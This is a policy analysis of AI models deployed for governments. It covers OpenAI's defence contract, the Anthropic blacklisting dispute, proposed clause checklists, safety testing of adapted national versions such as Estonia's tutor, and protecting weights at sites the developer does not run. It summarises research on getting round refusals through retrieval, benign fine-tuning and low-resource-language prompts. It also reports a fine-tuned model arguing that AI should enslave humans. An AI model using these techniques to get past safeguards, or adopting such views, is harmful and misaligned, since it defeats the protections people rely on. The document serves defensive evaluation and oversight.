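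OpenAI says the contract deals with changes in the rules by referring to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". The published clauses only partly support this. A sentence about testing cites one weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers to law and department policy without any date. The surveillance clauses give the year Congress passed each statute, which is the normal way to name a statute and does not specify which version applies. Unless an unpublished clause specifies the versions, the department could rewrite its own policy and then argue that the contract permits more. OpenAI would see a change in a public statute, but might never see one in a classified directive.

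The only remedy OpenAI mentions for a breach by the government is termination. Ending the contract would have a real effect if OpenAI still runs the service. But OpenAI would first have to prove the breach, and stopping an unlawful user would then mean withdrawing the model from all the lawful users too. It would also have to consider how the government might respond, having just seen what happened to Anthropic.

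### The dispute with Anthropic

The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that a monitor in Claude Gov gave them, and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

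OpenAI had criticised other developers for relying on usage policies as their main safeguard in national security work. The court's findings suggest that this was a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement. Anthropic's written prohibitions were clearer than those OpenAI later got, but Anthropic had almost no way to find out whether anyone broke them.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" wording. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the department's last offer contained some of Anthropic's own language, but Anthropic thought the department could still set the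 limits aside whenever it judged that necessary.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal that night.

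Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that two laws are involved. They have produced opposite results. One allows the department to exclude suppliers from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation under this law was illegal and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The department had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had any technical means of doing so, and the government fell back on arguing that it could not trust Anthropic.

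The challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it. The exclusion under the 2018 act stands until a court decides otherwise.

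The government's conduct was less consistent than its legal position. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the department's negotiator emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" on contract language. Agencies dropped Claude within days of Trump's order, and the department told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Yet Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around April. In a dispute, different parts of one government may cancel, continue and expand a developer's work at the same time, so the contract needs to specify which official can bind them.

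### Google and xAI

Fortune (2026) reported that Google and xAI, developer of the Grok models, also accepted "any lawful purpose" on classified networks. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safeguards, whereas Google agreed in April 2026 to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The account of Google's terms comes from The Information, a technology news site, and Google has not published the agreement.

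The reported wording on uses is also softer. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster relaying The Information's report, quotes a clause that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". In a contract, "should not" is weaker than "shall not". The oversight condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the clause would permit human-supervised mass surveillance. The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

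There are good reasons to let a government ask for different settings. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the arrangement to suit the agency's work. The phrase 9to5Google quotes, that Google will "assist in adjusting" its settings and filters, does not settle whether Google can turn a request down, which is what matters in its case.

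Less is known about xAI. Bloomberg reported in February that it had a deal to run Grok on the classified cloud, but there is no reliable public account of who may change Grok's safety settings there. Biddle found no "System Oversight" section in the released papers for either Google or xAI, but this is weak evidence because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil alongside Google's Gemini on 31 August. A developer that insists on strict terms now competes with several that have already accepted looser ones.

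### Vetoes and responsibility

The government argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces act. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will keep working. In the Washington appeal, the government's lawyer similarly warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. A Lawfare analysis found serious legal faults in the designation but accepted that the government had some reason to worry about Anthropic's reliability.

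Developers reply that they know where their models fail and that others will hold them responsible for the results. Amodei told the department that he based his proposed limits on Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, and that he was not second-guessing military expertise. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. Congress is far from filling that gap, according to Axios, so a contract may be the only place to set a limit. A company can also hardly answer for uses it has no way of seeing. When a reporter asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

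These positions conflict less than the public argument suggested. A limit signed by both parties before delivery gives the supplier no veto, because the government has agreed to it and can buy from someone else if it won't. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the department could have stopped buying Claude. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government's objection is much stronger when a supplier decides individual cases during an operation, because no military could sensibly depend on getting approval that way. Anthropic came close to this in December 2025. According to the department's negotiator, it said that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line.

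OpenAI's arrangement may give it more practical power than Anthropic had. Its classifier can immediately block a lawful request, and an update can quickly change what it blocks. The department seems to have accepted this, yet it described Anthropic's unenforceable clause as an attempt to seize a veto. A better contract would leave the developer in control of the safeguards, require notice before they change, and specify who can grant an urgent exception.

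### A clause checklist

The terms below are a starting point for negotiation, and their time limits are suggestions. The terms assume that the operator may hold the weights. The last term matters less if the developer runs the deployment itself, entirely in the cloud.

| Subject | Term to seek | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Control of safeguards | Only the developer may change classifiers, filters and refusal training, and it may not go below a minimum set out in the contract. Named officials on both sides sign each exemption, including urgent ones. | The configuration on the machines differs from the signed list. |
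| Log access | The operator keeps requests, answers and alerts for at least a year. Cleared developer staff may read the records behind an alert. If secrecy rules forbid this, an independent government reviewer reads them and gives the developer a summary. | Records are missing, or the operator refuses a request to see them. |
| Audit | An auditor who works for neither party inspects the deployment every year and after any serious incident. The auditor may see the signed contract and every exemption. | The operator postpones an inspection or restricts its scope. |
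| Notice of incidents | The operator tells the developer within 24 hours about suspected theft of weights, a disabled safeguard or serious harm. The developer gives the same notice of dangerous faults it finds elsewhere. | The logs show that staff knew earlier than they reported. |
| Updates | The developer gives notice of every change and explains its effect. The operator tests urgent safety updates and installs them within 14 days, or explains in writing why it cannot. | A monthly inventory lists an outdated version. |
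| Subcontractors | Every cloud company and contractor with access signs the same safety terms, and the developer may enforce them directly. | The access list includes a company that has not signed. |
| Suspension | The developer may suspend a user, then a function, then the whole service, on grounds listed in the contract. A joint panel reviews each suspension within 48 hours. Operations already under way have an agreed fallback. | A suspended account remains active, or the developer suspends one on a ground that is not listed. |
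| Return of weights | When the contract ends, the operator returns or destroys every copy, including backups and fine-tuned versions. The developer's staff witness this, and a senior official certifies it. | An inventory of copies does not match the destruction record. A secret copy might never show. |

The subcontractor term is easy to overlook. Anthropic's limits applied to the department through partner platforms and a main contractor, so the organisation using Claude was not always the one that had accepted Anthropic's terms.

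If a government will agree to only a few of these terms, the developer should press first for access to logs and the right to audit. Even a much stricter version of OpenAI's surveillance clause would protect nobody if no one could detect a breach. A developer that gets neither should treat the remaining promises as statements of intent, and decide which model to supply assuming it will not learn how people use it.

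## Adapting the model and testing the adapted version

A government that buys a national version of a model is asking for changes to a model that has already passed the developer's tests. These changes may range from a paragraph of instructions to further training, and even changes made with no harmful intent can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Four ways to adapt a model

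Written instructions are the lightest way to adapt a model. The system adds them to every conversation, for example to make the model answer in Estonian or cite national law. They leave the weights unchanged, and an auditor can read them. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. The October 2025 edition puts a small set of "root" rules that nobody can override at the top, followed by rules that only OpenAI can set, instructions from the customer who builds an application, and requests from the person using it (OpenAI, 2025). A ministry's instructions would normally outrank those of its own staff but not OpenAI's. The ranking helps only if the model follows it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. A broad instruction such as "answer every question from an investigator in full" might therefore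 lead the model to answer questions it should refuse.

Retrieval searches a collection of documents, such as a country's statutes, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Officials can update the collection without training the model. A retrieved document may contain hidden instructions. A less obvious risk is that retrieval can make a model's answers less safe, even when the documents are harmless. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) put more than 5,000 harmful questions to 11 models with and without retrieval. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, one of the safer models, rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with retrieval. A ministry that uses retrieval may therefore have to retest whether the model refuses harmful requests, even if it never changes the model's weights.

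Filters block or rewrite requests and answers. A government may want an extra filter for content its law prohibits, or a looser one for its own specialists. A classifier trained mainly on English may miss a dangerous request in another language. A national filter that rewrites requests before they reach the developer's classifier may remove the words the classifier needs to detect a dangerous request. OpenAI's Model Spec is of little help in testing filters because, as *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains, it describes the model and not the whole product.

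Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than other kinds of adaptation because it can alter the refusals the model learned in training. Nobody can tell from the weights which refusals have been lost, so the only way to find out is to test the model with requests it should refuse.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of refusals. Further training on examples in which the model always helps can make it refuse less reliably, even if every example is harmless.

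Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested each model on 330 harmful requests before and after. Llama-2-7b-Chat went from complying with 0.3% of the requests to about 16%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, went from about 5% to over 30%.

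In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched harmless training sets for the examples that did the most damage to a model's safety. Fine-tuning on just 100 of them severely weakened safety in seven models. A random hundred would presumably do less damage, but a ministry still cannot assume that a training set is safe just because it is small and officials have read every line.

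Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss from fine-tuning. By choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of training steps more carefully, they cut unsafe answers from Llama models from 16% to about 5%, with no loss of usefulness. They detected unsafe answers by looking for keywords, which is a crude method. Still, the result suggests that an experienced team can avoid most of the safety loss, but that a ministry's contractor who accepts the default settings might not.

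Training data can also be harmful in ways that its owner has not noticed. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not point them out. On a set of unrelated questions chosen to reveal the effect, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, sometimes arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. This is a risk for a government that wants a coding assistant trained on its own old software, which is likely to contain security holes.

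Most of these models are smaller or older than the ones governments now buy, so the experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. A developer can also mix examples of refusals into the training data, but a government doing its own fine-tuning may not know how to do this. Even so, the effect still needs to be measured in the adapted model.

### Safeguards in less-used languages

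Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English but with 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in all four of the languages with the least training data (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani) would have succeeded with 79% of them, compared with 11% for four languages with plentiful training data, including Modern Standard Arabic. Developers have had three years to improve on GPT-4, so the gap has probably narrowed.

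*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports a joint test that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with government bodies from several other countries. They tested two models with published weights, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, as did the reliability of the automated judge, a language model that graded the answers. A tester who relies on such a judge may therefore conclude that a model behaved well when the judge graded its answers wrongly because it handles the language poorly.

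Fine-tuning in one language can also weaken refusals in others. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2025) found that a few harmful examples in a single language were enough to compromise a model across many languages. Those examples were malicious, and fine-tuning on Estonian schoolbooks should not be expected to have the same effect. An Estonian version still needs tests in English and Russian, because Estonian students will use both.

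### The Estonian student version

Estonia has the best-documented national version of ChatGPT. In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it would supply ChatGPT Edu, its product for schools and universities, to the country's secondary schools (OpenAI, 2025). The deal became part of AI Leap, a national programme that the state and private donors fund equally.

Estonia wanted a tutor that would not do students' homework for them. An education ministry official says in The Innovator's *Estonia’s AI Leap* that the model "doesn't give an answer" but asks a question that leads the student towards one. The ministry, university researchers and OpenAI tailored the student app together, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, says the app is based on ChatGPT but behaves very differently.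 A tester would first want to know whether OpenAI achieved this with instructions, fine-tuning or both, but public accounts don't make that clear.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) counted over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers among the app's users. In November, Eurydice, the EU's information network on education systems, reported that AI Leap was expanding across general and vocational schools.

Students have been less enthusiastic than the ministry. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's education report, gives the results of a survey of 182 users of the student app, ITI. They rated it 3.07 out of 5. Its net promoter score, the percentage of users who would warmly recommend it minus the percentage who would warn others against it, was −27.5. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these figures. The survey covered fewer than 1% of the students, and a tutor that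 withholds answers was unlikely to be popular, so the ratings don't show whether students learn. The report contains no results on learning yet.

The low rating matters for safety because if students return to the ordinary ChatGPT, they lose whatever protections the school version adds. A technology coordinator at a Tallinn school told The Innovator that most students wanted to use the programs they already had.

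The tutor's main feature, replying to questions with questions, also needs its own safety test. A student who writes that a friend has swallowed a bottle of pills needs a direct answer immediately, but the model might ask a question first. A test set made only of dangerous requests would not reveal this problem, so the testers should include emergencies, written in Estonian the way teenagers write.

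### The version for the UAE government

Semafor reported on 6 February 2026 that OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 were building a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the UAE's government (Albergotti, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials confirmed that the version was for the government, and the other details came from unnamed people familiar with the work. They expected it to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and said that it might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would continue to offer the global ChatGPT in the country, with notices telling users when local law had affected an answer.

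It is unclear what became of this version. Neither OpenAI nor the UAE appears to have announced its launch or cancellation, but they have announced other work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. One covers a project that turns government rules into a form AI systems can read, so that a model can help officials check permit applications. A pilot for food imports is already running on chips in Emirati data centres, through OpenAI's local inference service. Under another agreement, the G42 subsidiary Inception42 will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools. A senior official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, that the partnership began early in the year, at about the time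 of the Semafor report. The tuned version may have turned into this work, may be in use without an announcement, or may never have been finished.

The permit project is much easier to check than a chatbot with a political outlook. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. A tester could run the system on a few hundred old applications with known outcomes and see how often it applies the wrong rule, but there is no comparable set of known answers for questions about the royal family.

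### What OpenAI's localisation policy leaves open

OpenAI published its policy on national versions, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the same day as the Semafor report. The policy has two tiers.

The upper tier consists of red lines that apply to every deployment, expressly including OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It will not allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or manipulation, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode participation in civic processes. It also commits to safeguarding privacy.

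The lower tier applies only when OpenAI provides a product directly to consumers. For these products, OpenAI promises people easy access to safety-critical information. It also promises that localisation will not change the substance or balance of the facts, though it may change language or tone. If the law requires an omission, OpenAI will disclose in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why.

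The red lines apply to a government's own version, but the consumer principles do not necessarily apply. The October 2025 Spec encourages organisations that run their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow those principles but does not require it. These organisations seem to include Estonia's schools, even though the policy presents Estonia as its main example of localisation. The principles would almost certainly be optional too for a version that the UAE government ordered for its own staff.

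The red lines do not clearly forbid such a version from defending the monarchy's record and leaving out its critics without telling the official who is using it. If officials used it to produce propaganda on a large scale, OpenAI could call that manipulation. A one-sided briefing for a civil servant is harder to classify, and the policy does not define manipulation.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for letting customers change the model's point of view. A company that wants a chatbot to promote its own products, or a debating club that wants a one-sided speech, is doing nothing wrong. The Spec makes objectivity a default that only an explicit instruction can change, and OpenAI argues that this keeps any change "transparent and legible". But the change is transparent only to whoever gives the instruction, which in a government version is the ministry. The Spec notes that users may not be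 aware of such instructions. If the slant comes from fine-tuning, there may be no instruction to find.

OpenAI's other answer is that people can always turn to the public ChatGPT. A civil servant whose network allows only the approved version cannot.

The Model Spec of 29 October 2026 does not appear to have closed the gap. It reorganises OpenAI's guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous edition and found the red-line principles unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that customers can change. But Mowshowitz noticed that the description of the root rules now puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws. In a country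 that restricts speech by law, this change might strengthen the case for omitting information, though it would not justify hiding the omission.

A government that wants the consumer promises should therefore write them into its contract. A developer asked to leave them out should find out why and record the answer with the other exemptions.

### A test procedure

The procedure below assumes the developer has already tested the original model and kept the results. The tester first freezes the adapted version and records every component, including the document collection, so that the new test results apply to one identifiable system.

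**Dangerous capabilities.** The tester reruns the developer's tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and other severe harms. A model that refuses may still have the capability, so the tester needs a version with its refusals reduced, which usually only the developer can supply. Training on statutes will rarely make a model more dangerous, so a short selection of the tests may be enough. A model trained on a defence laboratory's files needs all the tests, run with its documents and tools connected.

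To check whether adaptation has changed what the model refuses, testers give the original and adapted versions the same harmful requests under the same settings, and a grader marks the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The test set should also include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a customs officer's question about chemicals that smugglers use to make explosives. If the adapted version refuses these, officials will demand looser filters.

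**Language.** Native speakers write many of the prompts, because translated ones miss slang and local references. For the UAE, the prompts include standard written Arabic, the Emirati dialect, and Arabic typed in Latin letters. People who speak the language check a sample of the automated grades. The tester repeats the refusal comparison in English and in any other language users are likely to try.

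**Slant and omissions.** The original and adapted versions answer the same questions about the government, its critics and its neighbours, and reviewers from outside the government compare the facts that each includes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did something similar in 2025 when it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and found that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The same method would work on an American model adapted for an ally, but someone would have to be willing to apply it.

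A tester should check the whole system on the operator's hardware, because tests in the developer's data centre cannot show whether the operator forgot to install a classifier, compressed the weights to save memory or loaded old instructions. On site, the tester confirms that the files match the frozen version, reruns part of the refusal set and sends test requests that should set off an alarm. The system passes if the classifier blocks these requests, the alert reaches the named team and the team can suspend the account. At an air-gapped site, a cleared tester has to carry the prompts in and may be allowed to bring out only the totals, which are enough to compare with the developer's results. The tester should keep some of the prompts secret from both the developer and the operator, so that nobody can train the model to pass.

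Developers' frameworks mostly call for new tests when a model becomes more capable, so a deployment needs its own triggers for retesting. The triggers below are suggestions.

| Change | Tests before the new version goes into use |
|---|---|
| New or further-trained weights | The full procedure |
| Compressed weights or different chips | Refusals, then the on-site checks |
| New instructions for the whole system | Refusals, slant and omissions |
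| A new document collection or tool | Refusals with the addition connected, plus dangerous capabilities if the material is specialised |
| A changed filter or classifier | Planted requests and harmless lookalikes |
| A new language or group of users | Refusals and language |
| A serious failure here or at another site | Tests for that failure at every site |

### How many prompts are enough

An adapted version that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test could still have a true failure rate above zero. If the rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent prompts would be (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.0099, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

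Comparing two versions takes more. Suppose the original fails on 1% of prompts and the tester wants an 80% chance of noticing if the adapted version fails on 2%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of prompts for each version is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With only 300 prompts per version, the tester would expect three failures from one version and six from the other, a difference that could easily be luck.

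Large losses take far fewer prompts to detect. The same formula gives about 280 prompts per version for a rise from 1% to 5%, and fewer than 100 for a rise as large as the one An and colleagues measured with retrieval. A sensible plan is to run 300 prompts after every change, which will catch a serious loss within a day, and the full 2,300 before a launch or after any new training.

Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the adapted version fails on every prompt that the original fails on, about 780 prompts are enough to detect the rise from 1% to 2%. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, the tester still needs the full 2,300. The tester can't know in advance how much the failures will overlap, so it is safer to plan for 2,300.

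These numbers apply to each language separately. A tester who splits 900 prompts equally among Estonian, Russian and English and sees no failures can put the overall failure rate below about 0.33%, but the Estonian rate only below 1%. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of what people will ask. If a tester uses 300 rewordings of one question, the results provide an amount of evidence closer to that from one prompt than from 300 different ones.

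An attacker who can keep trying may still break a system that has a low failure rate on a fixed list of tests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%. The procedure therefore needs skilled people to attack the system freely for several days and list the weaknesses they find, which a failure rate does not identify.

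### Who may test

The developer is best equipped to test the adapted model because it has the original model's test results, the version with reduced refusals, and knowledge of which attacks have worked elsewhere. But it has a conflict of interest because it wants the sale, and at a closed site its testers may lack both the security clearance and the language skills they need.

The government knows its own language, law and users, and some governments now have a contractual right to test. In October 2026, an AI clause took effect at the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the American government. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the clause lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system "as deployed". Before a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to offer the successor alongside the old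 one for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. That is enough time for the whole procedure if the prompts are ready.

The clause has limits that other governments should consider before copying it. It requires "reasonable efforts" rather than a guarantee. The seven-day deadline for reporting a change that weakens guardrails starts only when the contractor identifies the change, and officials may have been using the weaker version for months by then. A contractor that buys the model from another company may be unable to offer the full testing period, because that company decides when to withdraw the old model.

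Governments have their own reasons to overlook problems in an adapted model. A ministry that has announced a launch date does not want to find a problem that could delay the launch, and a ministry that asked for a political slant will not report that slant as a defect.

Public AI security institutes are less tied to either side. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's systems in 2025. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the model could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had given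 them versions that refused fewer requests and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. An institute with only an ordinary account on a national version would probably find much less.

These institutes mostly examine a developer's main models, and they generally depend on the developer's cooperation. Each institute also belongs to a government. The UAE may not want American officials testing a system that its ministries use, and CAISI may be reluctant to embarrass an ally. A country could ask a third country's institute to test the system, or have its own institute test jointly with a foreign one, as Singapore and its partners did when they tested models in different languages.

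Universities could also do the testing, but they may not be independent of the project. In Estonia, researchers at the University of Tartu helped to build the student app, and a Tartu neuroscientist leads the team "overseeing and evaluating" the project, according to the podcast Education Futures. Stanford's involvement in the research on learning partly offsets this. OpenAI's education report recommends that governments commission independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto, as PyTorchKR notes. Safety tests should also be independent, and neither the supplier nor the ministry that ordered the system should be able to veto them.

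## Protecting the weights in a facility the developer does not run

Once an adapted model has passed its tests, the developer sends its weights to a facility whose operator controls entry, hires the staff and owns the cables. Published security guidance deals mostly with outside attackers and disloyal employees, and offers much less help against an operator that might take the weights itself.

### RAND's five levels

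RAND published its scale in 2024. Each level describes the attackers a system should withstand and includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | One measure RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Log every access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Keep weights on servers only, never on laptops |
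| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store weights on a completely isolated network or in sealed, specialised hardware |

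The levels are informed guesses, and RAND describes its lists of measures as benchmarks rather than a standard. The experts it interviewed disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. A contract that promises "SL4" therefore commits the parties to little unless it also specifies the measures and the testers.

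A developer's own security can fall short too. Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on a standard for SL5, said in the talk *Security* that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2.

RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. It warns that companies will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets on their own soil. In a sovereign deployment, the host state may also employ the guards. Taken literally, RAND's benchmarks would keep many such sites below SL3, which bars third-party services from having access to the weights. SL4 also bars third parties from entering the protected area.

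RAND expects some customers to run models on their own premises. At SL5, its highest security level, it calls for those copies to be kept in sealed devices that can run a model but cannot output its weights. In 2024 it knew of no such device. Without one, a reviewer should rate separately how well each site protects the weights from outsiders and from the site's operator. A military data centre could protect them very well from outsiders but badly from its own operator.

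### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, governments and data-centre companies, published the first draft (version 0.1) of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It is meant mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research, so applying it to a government's site requires inference.

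**Isolated enclaves.** The weights stay in a "weight enclave", a small network that contains only the systems that need them. It sits inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave, so large transfers between them are made on encrypted drives. This measure works fairly well in a facility someone else owns, because an inspector can trace the cables and the developer can refuse to deliver the weights until the layout is right. But a government that wants a backup site needs a second enclave with its own guards and custodians.

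The isolation also limits who can use the model, because any system with network access to protected information must itself be in a hardened zone. A classified laboratory could work that way, but full SL5 is the wrong target for a chatbot serving a whole civil service, because officials would be connecting from ordinary offices.

**Signed code.** Chips in the enclave run only programs that somebody has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. At another organisation's site, this protection depends on who holds the signing key. If the developer holds it, the operator's engineers cannot load a program that copies the weights to a file unless the developer signs it. A government may object to needing a foreign company's signature for an urgent fix to its own system. If the operator holds the key, its engineers can approve the copying program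 themselves. Requiring both parties to sign protects the weights as well as leaving the key with the developer, but the government would still need the developer's signature.

Thiergart and colleagues also warn that attackers could leak data by chaining approved operations that are each harmless on their own. They note that current commercial chips have no defence against this.

**Two-person rules.** Two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone is in the hardened zone, and sensitive operations on the weights need two approvals. This stops one bribed engineer, but not an employer who orders both engineers to make a copy. At a sovereign site, one of the two should therefore work for the developer. The draft suggests splitting cryptographic secrets between people, and the developer could keep its share outside the country, away from local pressure. The ministry would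 then depend on someone abroad for those operations, which is the sort of dependence it wanted to avoid.

To vet staff, the draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the American government's security clearance form, and people in the top two levels are also interviewed. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies have a limited ability to vet people, and they leave open how to screen those who aren't American citizens.

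A government can search criminal and intelligence records that no company sees, so it will probably be better than the developer at finding a foreign spy. But it vets people for loyalty to itself, and a loyal engineer might willingly copy a model on its instructions. Having the developer approve each administrator, which OpenAI has promised its partner countries, reduces this risk only a little. Limiting how many people can copy the weights helps more. At SL3, RAND would allow no more than 20, and the operator's staff should count towards that total.

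The draft borrows its construction rules from American rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, windows are generally forbidden, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Shielding stops attackers from reading the machines' radio emissions. Guards must answer an alarm within five or fifteen minutes, depending on how the site stores its material.

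Walls still work when someone else owns them, but it is hard for the developer to know what is inside them, because the owner chose the builders and can send them back later. Under the draft, the organisation's chief security officer or the site's security manager certifies the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification is meaningful. At a site the developer doesn't run, the certificate could come from the organisation the developer needs protection from.

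### How much a bandwidth cap buys

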